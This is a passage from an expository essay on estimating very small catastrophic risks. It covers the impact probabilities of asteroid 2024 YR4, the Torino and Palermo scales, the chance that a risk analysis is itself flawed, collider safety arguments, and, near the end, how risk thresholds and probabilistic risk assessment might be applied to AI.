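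A small error in the length of an asteroid's year grows with every lap, so the possible positions spread out along the orbit in a long, thin band. The calculation then becomes almost one-dimensional. If the positions along the band follow a bell curve, the impact probability is approximately

P = w/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the distance from the Earth to the asteroid's most likely position, σ is the standard deviation of the spread, and w is the width of the target. The Earth is 12,700 kilometres wide, but its gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise pass by. At 2024 YR4's speed, this widens the target to about 16,800 kilometres.

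NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) published the best estimate and the spread for 2024 YR4 after each update, so anyone can compare this formula's results with the official probabilities.

| Date in 2025 | Most likely miss distance (km) | Standard deviation (km) | Probability from the formula | JPL's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 2,550,000 | 3,210,000 | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| 22 January | 102,000 | 1,120,000 | 0.59% | 0.52% |
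| 5 February | 174,000 | 297,000 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 18 February | 123,000 | 153,000 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 20 February | 241,000 | 97,000 | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| 23 February | 268,000 | 69,000 | 0.005% | 0.004% |

Until 18 February, the spread of possible positions was shrinking while the Earth stayed well inside it, so the Earth took up a growing share of the spread. New observations then moved the most likely position away from the Earth and narrowed the spread further. By 23 February, the Earth was almost four standard deviations from the most likely position, and the impact probability had fallen sharply.

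ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* calls this rise and fall a well understood pattern. That is a good reason not to panic when the probability rises, but not a reason to discount it. A probability of 3 per cent already allows for a 97 per cent chance that the asteroid will miss. If the calculation is sound, the average of next week's possible values, weighted by their likelihood, must equal today's value. The many cases in which the probability rises slightly and then falls to zero are balanced by a few in which it climbs towards 100 per cent.

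JPL simulated how the estimated impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 might change as more observations came in. On 4 February, when the probability was 1.6 per cent, Farnocchia told the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) that it would probably drop below 0.1 per cent before the asteroid faded from view (*Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, 2025). In the worst of the simulated cases, it rose above 20 per cent.

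### The Torino scale

Few people can judge how much attention a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 50-metre asteroid hitting Earth deserves. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began working on a simple rating in the early 1990s and presented it at a workshop in Torino, Italy, in 1999. The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy.

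On the Torino scale, level 0 means the chance of a collision is effectively zero or the object is too small to do damage. Level 1 covers routine discoveries that pose no unusual danger. Levels 2 to 4 cover close encounters, and an asteroid reaches level 3 or 4 when its chance of hitting is at least 1 per cent and it could cause local or regional destruction. Levels 5 to 7 are for serious threats, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions. According to *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, an archived NASA page, level 10 catastrophes happen once in 100,000 years or less often.

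Three systems independently calculate impact probabilities: JPL's Sentry, ESA's Aegis and NEODyS in Italy. Because the Torino hazard scale uses only whole numbers, a small difference between their estimates can put an asteroid at different levels. Borzych reports that their first estimates for 2024 YR4, about 0.05 per cent, were within 20 per cent of one another. The two European systems nevertheless put the asteroid at level 1, while JPL put it at level 0.

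The Torino scale originally described levels 2 to 4 as "events meriting concern". In MIT's *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, Binzel acknowledged critics' complaints that the scale was frightening people. He and three colleagues, including Morrison and Chapman, changed the description to "meriting attention by astronomers" and level 1 to "normal", but kept the calculations behind the levels the same. In The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, Binzel says the new wording better describes the response each level merits.

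### Apophis

The asteroid Apophis has received the highest rating on the scale so far, level 4. In late December 2004 astronomers calculated a 2.7 per cent chance that it would hit the Earth on 13 April 2029, and it was more than 300 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region.

The alert lasted only a few days. Astronomers found Apophis in archive images that the Spacewatch survey had taken three months before the asteroid was discovered (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). With this longer record, they could rule out the 2029 impact without waiting for new observations. Apophis should pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface on the date of the possible impact.

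The new Torino wording was a response to alarms that came before Apophis. MIT announced the change in spring 2005, but the revised text had been published the previous autumn, after almost a year of consultation (MIT News, 2005).

### The Palermo scale

For their own use, astronomers wanted a scale that could rank hundreds of very small risks. Steven Chesley, Paul Chodas, Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans proposed the Palermo scale in 2002. It compares an asteroid's impact probability with the chance that some other object of at least the same energy will hit first:

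Palermo value = log10(P/(fT)), with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8).

Here P is the asteroid's impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, E is the energy in megatons, and f is the yearly background rate. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background risk over the same period. A value of −2 means it is a hundredth as threatening, and +2 means it is a hundred times as threatening.

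The exponent of −0.8 means an impact with ten times the energy is only about 6.3 times rarer. If deaths rise in proportion to energy, the largest impacts contribute most to expected deaths, which supports Spaceguard's decision to look for the largest asteroids first.

For 2024 YR4 at its peak, JPL assumed an energy of 7.7 megatons. The background rate is then 0.03 × 7.7^(−0.8), or 0.0059 a year, which is one impact every 171 years. From 18 February 2025 to 22 December 2032 is 7.84 years, so the background chance over that period is about 4.6 per cent. The Palermo value is

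log10(0.031/0.046) = −0.17.

JPL's official Palermo value was −0.18, and the difference comes from rounding the 3.1 per cent. ESA calculated a peak probability of 2.8 per cent and a Palermo value of −0.20. By either calculation, the asteroid posed about two-thirds of the background risk.

ESA's March newsletter lists the highest values since astronomers introduced the scale, including these five.

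| Asteroid | Highest Palermo value | Torino level at the time | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | +1.07 | 4 | 2029 |
| 2002 NT7 | +0.18 | 1 | 2019 |
| 1950 DA | +0.17 | Not defined | 2880 |
| 2024 YR4 | −0.20 | 3 | 2032 |
| 2004 VD17 | −0.23 | 2 | 2102 |

Apophis and 2024 YR4 had nearly the same chance of hitting the Earth, but the risk from Apophis was about 12 times the background risk because impacts of its energy are much rarer. The Palermo formula gives an energy of about 1,300 megatons for Apophis's score, and an impact of that energy is expected about once in 10,000 years. The Palermo and Torino scales can also rank asteroids differently. For example, 2002 NT7 scored higher than 2024 YR4 on the Palermo scale but two levels lower on the Torino scale. The Torino scale does not cover impacts more than a century away, so it has no level for 1950 DA. No known asteroid had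 a Palermo value above 0 in April 2026.

### Once in 170 years or once in 5,000

The Palermo value is only as reliable as the background impact rate in its denominator, and published rates for an asteroid like 2024 YR4 differ widely. The formula gives one impact every 171 years, while Farnocchia's slides give one about every 5,000 years. In January 2025, ESA (2025) wrote that an asteroid of this size hits every few thousand years. In its March newsletter, ESA changed this to every few centuries and concluded from the Palermo value that the case was "not so unusual".

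With a background rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, the same asteroid would have had a Palermo value of +1.3, higher than Apophis's record. ESA's conclusion depends heavily on the formula, which uses one simple curve for impacts of every size. ESA's newsletter also mentioned the explosion that flattened forest around Tunguska in Siberia in 1908. The chance of at least one such event between 1908 and 2025 was about 50 per cent at the formula's rate and about 2 per cent at 1 in 5,000 a year. But Tunguska is weak evidence for the formula's rate, because the period starts with the explosion and the size of the event is uncertain.

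Farnocchia used the lower rate, one impact every 5,000 years, to estimate how often an alert like this should happen. If impact probabilities are accurate, one in every hundred asteroids that reach 1 per cent will hit Earth, so astronomers should see such an alert about every 50 years. This assumes they find every impactor in advance, which they are far from doing at this size.

### The alert of 2025

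A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. By the end of the month it had reached level 1 on the Torino scale, a level that asteroids reach two or three times a year. The estimated probability of impact kept rising through January and on the 27th passed 1 per cent, the threshold for formal warnings. NASA notified other US agencies, and IAWN informed the United Nations and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies plan responses to asteroids.

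Astronomers then had to use larger and larger telescopes as the asteroid faded. They also looked for earlier images of it, as they had done for Apophis. Micheli and colleagues report that the Chilean survey's team found one usable image, from 25 December, in which the asteroid was a faint streak. Moonlight stopped observations for about a week in February. The probability peaked soon afterwards, and observations from some of the world's largest telescopes then brought it down. IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) on 24 February, with a probability of 0.004 per cent.

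The asteroid was about to disappear from view until 2028. If the probability of impact had still been several per cent when it disappeared, governments would have had to decide whether to start building a spacecraft to deflect it before they could find out whether they needed one. Sky at Night Magazine reports that the planning group could have begun to consider such a mission if the probability had stayed above 1 per cent.

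### A possible impact on the Moon

The observations that ruled out a collision with the Earth left a chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon on the same day. A lunar impact would not have threatened people on the ground, but debris could have damaged satellites. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025, the probability of a lunar impact was about 4 per cent.

The bell-curve formula also works for a lunar impact. According to the distances published in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026), the paths that hit the Moon covered a strip 2,630 kilometres wide, centred 9,800 kilometres from the asteroid's most likely position. The standard deviation of the predicted position was 23,000 kilometres. These figures give an impact probability of 4.2 per cent.

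Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 for an answer, but Webb photographed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026. It was then about 25 times fainter than the faintest object telescopes on the ground can detect. Three groups within the team measured its position separately and got consistent results. The new data reduced the standard deviation from 23,000 to 720 kilometres and put the lunar strip about 28 standard deviations away. De Wit and colleagues expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. They also ruled out an impact with the Earth in 2047, which was already unlikely, and any other for the next 100 years.

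Archive images from 2016 may eventually confirm the calculated orbit of the asteroid 2024 YR4. The paper *2024 YR4* (2026) identifies possible traces of the asteroid in these images. If the traces are real, they would extend its observed record by about eight years.

### Where judgment enters

Astronomers have to decide how much weight to give each measurement and whether to reject any that fit badly. As the estimated impact probability of 2024 YR4 approached 1 per cent, analysts from the three centres met to compare these choices. Farnocchia records that they accepted minor differences but agreed that all three should cross the 1 per cent line at the same time. This avoided a confusing public disagreement, but it made their agreement on 27 January less than wholly independent evidence. That matters little in this case because their estimates had been close from the start.

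An old photograph can also be evidence against an impact if it does not show the asteroid where it would have been on a collision course. The analyst must judge whether the asteroid would have been bright enough to see. Farnocchia recommended using such evidence only as a last resort and after independent review.

Damage estimates require more judgment. Before Webb measured 2024 YR4's heat, astronomers had to infer its size from its brightness, and a dark asteroid must be larger than a pale one to look equally bright. The plausible range was 40 to 90 metres. Energy rises with the cube of the diameter, so a 90-metre asteroid would have 11 times the energy of a 40-metre one. At the peak impact probability, the Palermo value would have ranged from about −0.5 to +0.3 depending on size alone. Webb later narrowed the estimate to 60 metres, plus or minus 7.

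Even when an asteroid's size is known, the number of deaths depends on its density and strength, the angle at which it arrives and how many people live below. In 2003 Stokes's team simplified the calculation by assuming that all objects of the same size had the same typical properties. In January 2025 the possible impact points for 2024 YR4 lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across Africa to Bangladesh, so the same explosion could have happened over open ocean or a large city.

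The 1 per cent threshold does not come from a calculation either. A 0.9 per cent chance of losing a city may deserve more attention than a 2 per cent chance of an explosion over the ocean. But with a fixed threshold, officials do not have to argue about whether to issue a warning while the probability is changing.

### Why orbital probabilities are easier to trust

An impact probability is a subjective probability, because the asteroid will either hit or miss and only the astronomers' knowledge is uncertain. The chance of a meltdown at a particular reactor is also subjective, but the physics of an asteroid is far simpler. Gravity almost completely determines its path, whereas a reactor's safety depends on operators, maintenance and backup pumps. De Wit and colleagues checked the main effect that a gravity-only calculation omits, the slight push an asteroid gets as it radiates the Sun's heat,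 and found that it added only 5 per cent to the uncertainty.

Astronomers can also test their model without waiting for a disaster, because they can check each prediction against later observations. When Webb found 2024 YR4 in 2026, the asteroid was half a standard deviation from its predicted position. If the model's error bars were badly understated, repeated tests like this would probably have exposed the problem. Engineers can test their estimates of how often a pump fails, but they have no similar way to check their estimates for the whole chain of failures that leads to a meltdown.

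Astronomers have checked the method against a few small impacts. In October 2008 they found an asteroid about 4 metres wide, named 2008 TC3, less than a day before it hit. They correctly predicted that it would enter the atmosphere over northern Sudan.

A single error can still affect many results at once, like a common-cause failure in a reactor. A telescope with a faulty clock would shift all its measurements in the same direction, and all three centres use the same observations. Farnocchia noted that because many observatories tracked 2024 YR4, the analysts did not follow the bias of any single one. The observations are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, whereas the reviewers of WASH-1400 struggled to find the basis of its numbers.

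These advantages apply to the orbit, and much less to the background rate or the damage. The two background rates for an asteroid of 2024 YR4's size differ by a factor of about 30, a gap comparable to those in disputes over reactor accidents. More complete surveys should narrow it. Borzych expects NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys. Alerts should then become more common, although the Earth will be in no greater danger. De Wit and colleagues warn that many of the new objects will quickly become too faint to follow from the ground, so astronomers may sometimes be unable to resolve a worrying probability for years.

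## The chance that the risk analysis is itself wrong

Astronomers can check an asteroid's predicted position within days, but analysts have no such test for most estimates of very small risks. A mistake in one of these estimates may be far more likely than the disaster itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of one in a billion is the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. An estimate of the actual chance must also allow for the argument being wrong.

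### The second term

Let A mean that the analysis is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that". The rules of probability then give

P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 10^−9 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, suppose the risk is 10^−4. The total is

10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 0.001 = 1.01 × 10^−7,

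or about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the reported figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the second term. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, which gives a total of about one in a million.

The same correction hardly matters for an ordinary risk. If the analysis had reported 10 per cent, the corrected total would still be almost exactly 10 per cent. A flawed analysis may have overstated the danger, so the correction can raise or lower the estimate. But when the reported figure is 10^−9, almost any other value is higher.

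### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues treat a risk analysis as sound only if its theory is adequate, its model applies that theory properly to the case, and its calculations are correct. If the chances are 99.9 per cent for the theory, 99 per cent for the model and 99.9 per cent for the calculations, the analysis has a 1.2 per cent chance of being flawed, mostly because of the model. They find the usual distinction between model uncertainty and doubt about input values too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic errors and failures of the underlying science.

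Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplies extra heat. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

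Their example of a failed model comes from Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

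Castle Bravo is good evidence that skilled physicists can miss an important process even when they know the stakes are high. It cannot show how often they do, because Ord and colleagues chose it because the prediction failed, and did not count the tests that went as predicted.

Before the first atomic test, physicists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and their analysis held up. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers it a fairly definitive refutation of that possibility, although the physicists admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed.

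They gave no probability of catastrophe. But in an interview published in 1959, Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested Compton had made the number up.

### How often scientific work fails

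Nobody has measured how often risk analyses contain serious errors, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of work.

| Work examined | Error counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Formal retraction | 0.006% |
| The same papers, if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones | Formal retraction, estimated by a model | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drugs given in hospitals | Wrong dose | 1% to 2% |
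| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | Mostly rounding and copying errors | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | Errors found by auditors | About 88% |

The highest error rates include many slips that would not change a conclusion. Retractions are a better measure of serious flaws, but they miss the ones nobody has noticed, and only about 62 per cent of retractions are due to unintentional errors. Physics may also be more reliable than medicine. Given these figures, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance that a complicated new argument is seriously flawed, but 1 in 100 is equally consistent with them.

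Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, borrows rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 for the chance that a collider safety assessment is wrong. The 1 in 10 rate is too high for this purpose because it comes from the study that counted mostly rounding and copying errors.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

Ord and colleagues apply their argument mainly to particle colliders. The first detailed dispute concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which started up in 2000. Critics feared that it might create a black hole or tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. They also feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

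Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, based part of their reply on cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike one another and everything else in space. Nature has produced about 10^47 collisions like RHIC's in the region of space whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. If all of nature's collisions together should have caused at most one collapse of empty space, the chance of RHIC causing one is at most

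(2 × 10^11)/10^47 = 2 × 10^−36.

The argument is weaker for strangelets. Cosmic-ray iron has hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times without destroying the Moon. But RHIC would collide gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays. Any strangelets produced by cosmic rays would also be moving at high speed and might break up in the lunar soil, while a collider's head-on collisions could leave them almost at rest. The team's upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC ranged from 2 × 10^−11 to 10^−5, depending on how it dealt with these differences.

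A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, reasoned that strangelets made in space would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. They used the observed rate of supernovae to derive a bound on the risk of 2 × 10^−8 over ten years. Their argument took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. Critics had already found a possible gap, because a strangelet that decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second would never reach a star but might last long enough to do harm at RHIC.

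Kent objected to physicists treating these bounds as reassuring. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10^−8 means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that anyone would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Dar's group had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their bound allows for one expected destruction of the Earth in that time. The Brookhaven reviewers called a bound of 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of their review, but withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them.

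The lunar bounds are also weaker than they look. They assume that the expected number of dangerous strangelets produced by cosmic rays on the Moon so far is one, which would still have given the Moon a 37 per cent chance of surviving. By the 3/N rule, a 95 per cent bound would be three times higher. Kent himself mistakenly overstated the review's weakest bound by a factor of two, and corrected the error in 2015, 12 years later, after Johnson asked about the figure.

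### The bias in having survived

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people could only find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. They tried to avoid this bias by using the Earth's fairly late formation, since most observers should live on planets that formed early if catastrophes were common. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural catastrophes destroy a planet like the Earth at most once in a billion years, and from this they derived a bound of 10^−12 a year on the risk from colliders.

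Ord and colleagues treat this as a proven flaw in the case for RHIC, which had by then been running for five years. But the correction may be wrong too. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* points out that if catastrophes happen at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving a given number of years is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date gives no evidence about the rate.

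Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on separate reasons to doubt each of the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet, rather than on the cosmic-ray bounds. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small pieces of it would have to last long enough, carry negative charge, and be something the collider could make. The team also observed that no bound holds if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Kent accepted that their argument might be a defensible case for safety, but it was not the one the laboratory had publicised.

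### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, started up in 2008. Johnson recounts how the argument that colliders would not produce dangerous black holes had changed over the previous decade. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions too small to notice. In 2003 a CERN report argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether it happens.

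Johnson suspects that the researchers were defending a conclusion they had already reached, and he notes that the CERN theorist John Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". But honest researchers would also have replaced weak arguments with better ones. Within five years, one safety argument had failed and another had come into doubt. Neither setback showed that the collider was dangerous, but together they make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look too low for arguments at the frontier of physics.

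CERN's next review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), returned to cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth. The LHC was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors, so the Earth has already undergone as many collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes would produce. For all the stars in the visible universe, the figure is about 10^31 programmes. By the 3/N rule, the Earth's survival limits the risk from one LHC programme to about 3 in 100,000, and the stars' survival limits it to about 3 × 10^−31. These limits apply only if the natural collisions are equivalent to the LHC's, and speed is again a difference, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

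Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this difference through several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed:

- General quantum principles, and not only Hawking's calculation, imply that such a black hole would decay in about 10^−27 seconds.
- If it were stable, it would usually start with an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which still exist. To escape this argument, a black hole would have to lose its charge through a process much like the decay that critics assume does not happen.
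- If it were stable and neutral, its growth would depend on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, dense dead stars that astronomers know to be over a billion years old.

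The two ranges in the last argument overlap, so every case falls under at least one half of it. But Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, described a different kind of black hole, which would give off harmful radiation as it swallowed matter and leave no trace that astronomers would have noticed. He disputed only the starting assumptions, not the calculations, so in Ord and colleagues' terms this is a dispute about the model.

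In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^−40. Johnson explains in a footnote that this is the chance that a certain white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, but he discusses it as if it were the chance of disaster. The star's survival is very strong evidence of safety if the model is right, but the figure does not include the chance that the model is wrong.

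### How far independent arguments help

A second safety argument adds less protection if the same flaw can undermine both. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk is 10^−9 if at least one is sound, and the risk is 10^−4 if both fail. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail one time in a million, and the total risk is 1.1 × 10^−9, of which only 10^−10 comes from both failing. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, they fail together one time in 10,000, and the total is 1.1 × 10^−8, ten times higher. Reactors have a similar problem, called common-cause failure, when one fault disables several pumps.

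The arguments of Giddings and Mangano are partly independent. White dwarfs would be evidence of safety even if Hawking radiation did not exist, but the first two arguments both depend on quantum theory. The reviewers were less independent. Mangano was one of the five members of the group that endorsed his study, and four of the five worked in CERN's theory division.

Several reviews can miss the same error, as happened during the LHC's construction. In 2007 one of its magnet units burst during a test because the designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces, which four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed. Four independent reviews would be unlikely to all miss such a simple fault, so the reviewers probably shared an assumption.

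### Whether error sets a floor

The best estimate of a risk depends partly on how likely a disaster is if the safety assessment is flawed, so it can be lower than the chance of a flaw. Some readers conclude instead that nobody can justify a probability below the rate at which experts make mistakes. Johnson comes close to this when he writes that the ceiling on the LHC's risk must mostly be the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. He is right about the ceiling, because it allows for certain disaster if the assessment fails. For a reported risk of 10^−9 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the best estimate varies greatly with the chance of disaster given a flaw, as shown below.

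| Risk if the analysis is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 × 10^−5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 × 10^−7 |
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 × 10^−9 |

If a flaw makes the analysis worthless, the probability of disaster is roughly what a careful person would have estimated without the analysis. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can therefore reduce that starting probability by a factor of about 1,000 at most. This does not set one minimum for all risks, because the starting probability may already be tiny.

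Ord and colleagues accept this, citing the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people could not run lotteries without being able to predict probabilities below one in a million. An error in a lottery's published odds would rarely turn a chance of 1 in 10 million into 1 in 100. Similarly, if a mistake left astronomers knowing nothing about a 60-metre asteroid's orbit, its chance of hitting the Earth in a given year would still be only about 2 in a billion. A smaller mistake about an asteroid due to pass close by could matter more.

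The starting probability for a new kind of experiment is much harder to judge. Ord and colleagues consider the LHC, supposing the public were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety case is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to be below 1.5 × 10^−7. If the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and wanted further analysis before CERN relied on the safety report.

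Physicists could have offered such an argument, because one flaw would not make every step towards disaster likely. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the LHC can make black holes, a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would be stable, and a 1 in 10 chance that stable ones would be neutral and grow fast. The product is 1 in 100,000, which is 150 times smaller than the required 0.15 per cent. But these figures are invented, as most figures for unknown physics would be, and one deep error in quantum theory could raise several of them together. People can use the formula to see which judgments the answer depends on, but they still have to make those judgments themselves.

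Critics have also complained that the argument would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which someone claims a disaster large enough to make even a tiny probability decisive. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to cause a disaster than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel. That answer doesn't extend to colliders, because theorists had described a way they might cause a disaster.

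They also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a reported 10^−9 at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is 10^−6. The average is about 10^−7, still a hundred times the reported figure.

### What an analyst should report

An analyst can state the calculated risk and its assumptions, then give separate ranges for the chance that the analysis is seriously flawed and for the risk if it is. Suppose the calculated risk is 10^−9, the chance of a serious flaw is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the risk given a flaw is between 10^−6 and 10^−4. The total risk is then between about 2 × 10^−9 and 10^−6. This range is less precise than a single figure, but readers can see which inputs are judgments and replace any number they dispute.

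CERN avoided numerical estimates. Its chief science officer said staff had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero, not very small. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The CERN review that relied on them changed this to "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described that review as proof of safety. Each version sounded more certain than the last, although nobody had added evidence. Physicists had a reason to avoid giving numbers, because the public may mistake an upper bound for an estimate, but a report can explain the difference.

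Analysts can also make a flaw less likely. Ord and colleagues recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations and check whether different theories give the same answer. They would also have one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. If the model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with the record. Kent wants governments to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment is ready, and to consult experts with no stake in it. He suggests a limit of about 10^−15 a year for the risk of destroying the Earth, based on a comparison with radiation policy. A single argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed could show that an experiment meets this limit only if the probability of disaster before considering the argument were below about 10^−12 a year.

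Johnson doubts that judges can assess such numbers and proposes that they examine the people and reasoning behind a safety case, asking whether the experts' careers depended on the answer and whether the argument was simple enough to leave little room for bias. These questions help a judge decide how far to trust an analysis, but a biased expert can still be right, and a simple argument can leave out something important.

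Analysts must also reconsider a safety case when the machine changes. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) redid the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. It recalculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and used white dwarfs and neutron stars to test a range of theories that earlier work had not covered. It ruled out stable charged black holes, leaving neutral ones as the harder case.

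## Applying these methods to AI

Developers of advanced AI systems are under pressure to estimate the chance of disasters that have not happened, as the AEC was in the 1950s. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments companies made at an AI summit in Seoul all ask for risk assessments but largely leave the method open. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on what these methods are. Researchers have made their most detailed attempts at modeling AI risk in cybercrime, where they have some record of past attacks and losses.

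### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, adding safeguards when tests show that a system has a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could apply such a limit directly when deciding whether to release a system, or indirectly, for example to choose the level of ability at which stronger safeguards begin.

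Nuclear regulators also use indirect measures of harm, such as the rate of large early releases of radioactive material, but they can convert a limit on these measures into a risk of death for people living near a plant. AI companies have no agreed way to convert a test score into expected deaths or losses, so they cannot say how much risk a capability threshold allows.

### Risk assessment without failure rates

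*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) redesigns PRA for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors work through a list covering the system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

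They use bands because nobody can yet divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as a fault tree requires. Such a system learns its decision rules from data, its developers cannot easily inspect those rules, and a new release may change them. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

A band reflects uncertainty better than a precise figure, but assessors still need evidence to choose it. Multiplying wide bands also produces even wider ones. If a path to harm has three links and each probability could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. A systematic list has a clearer benefit because it makes assessors consider combinations that people rarely discuss. This might have helped Rasmussen's team with fires, though a list can also leave things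 out.

### Five hacking puzzles and a 25 per cent baseline

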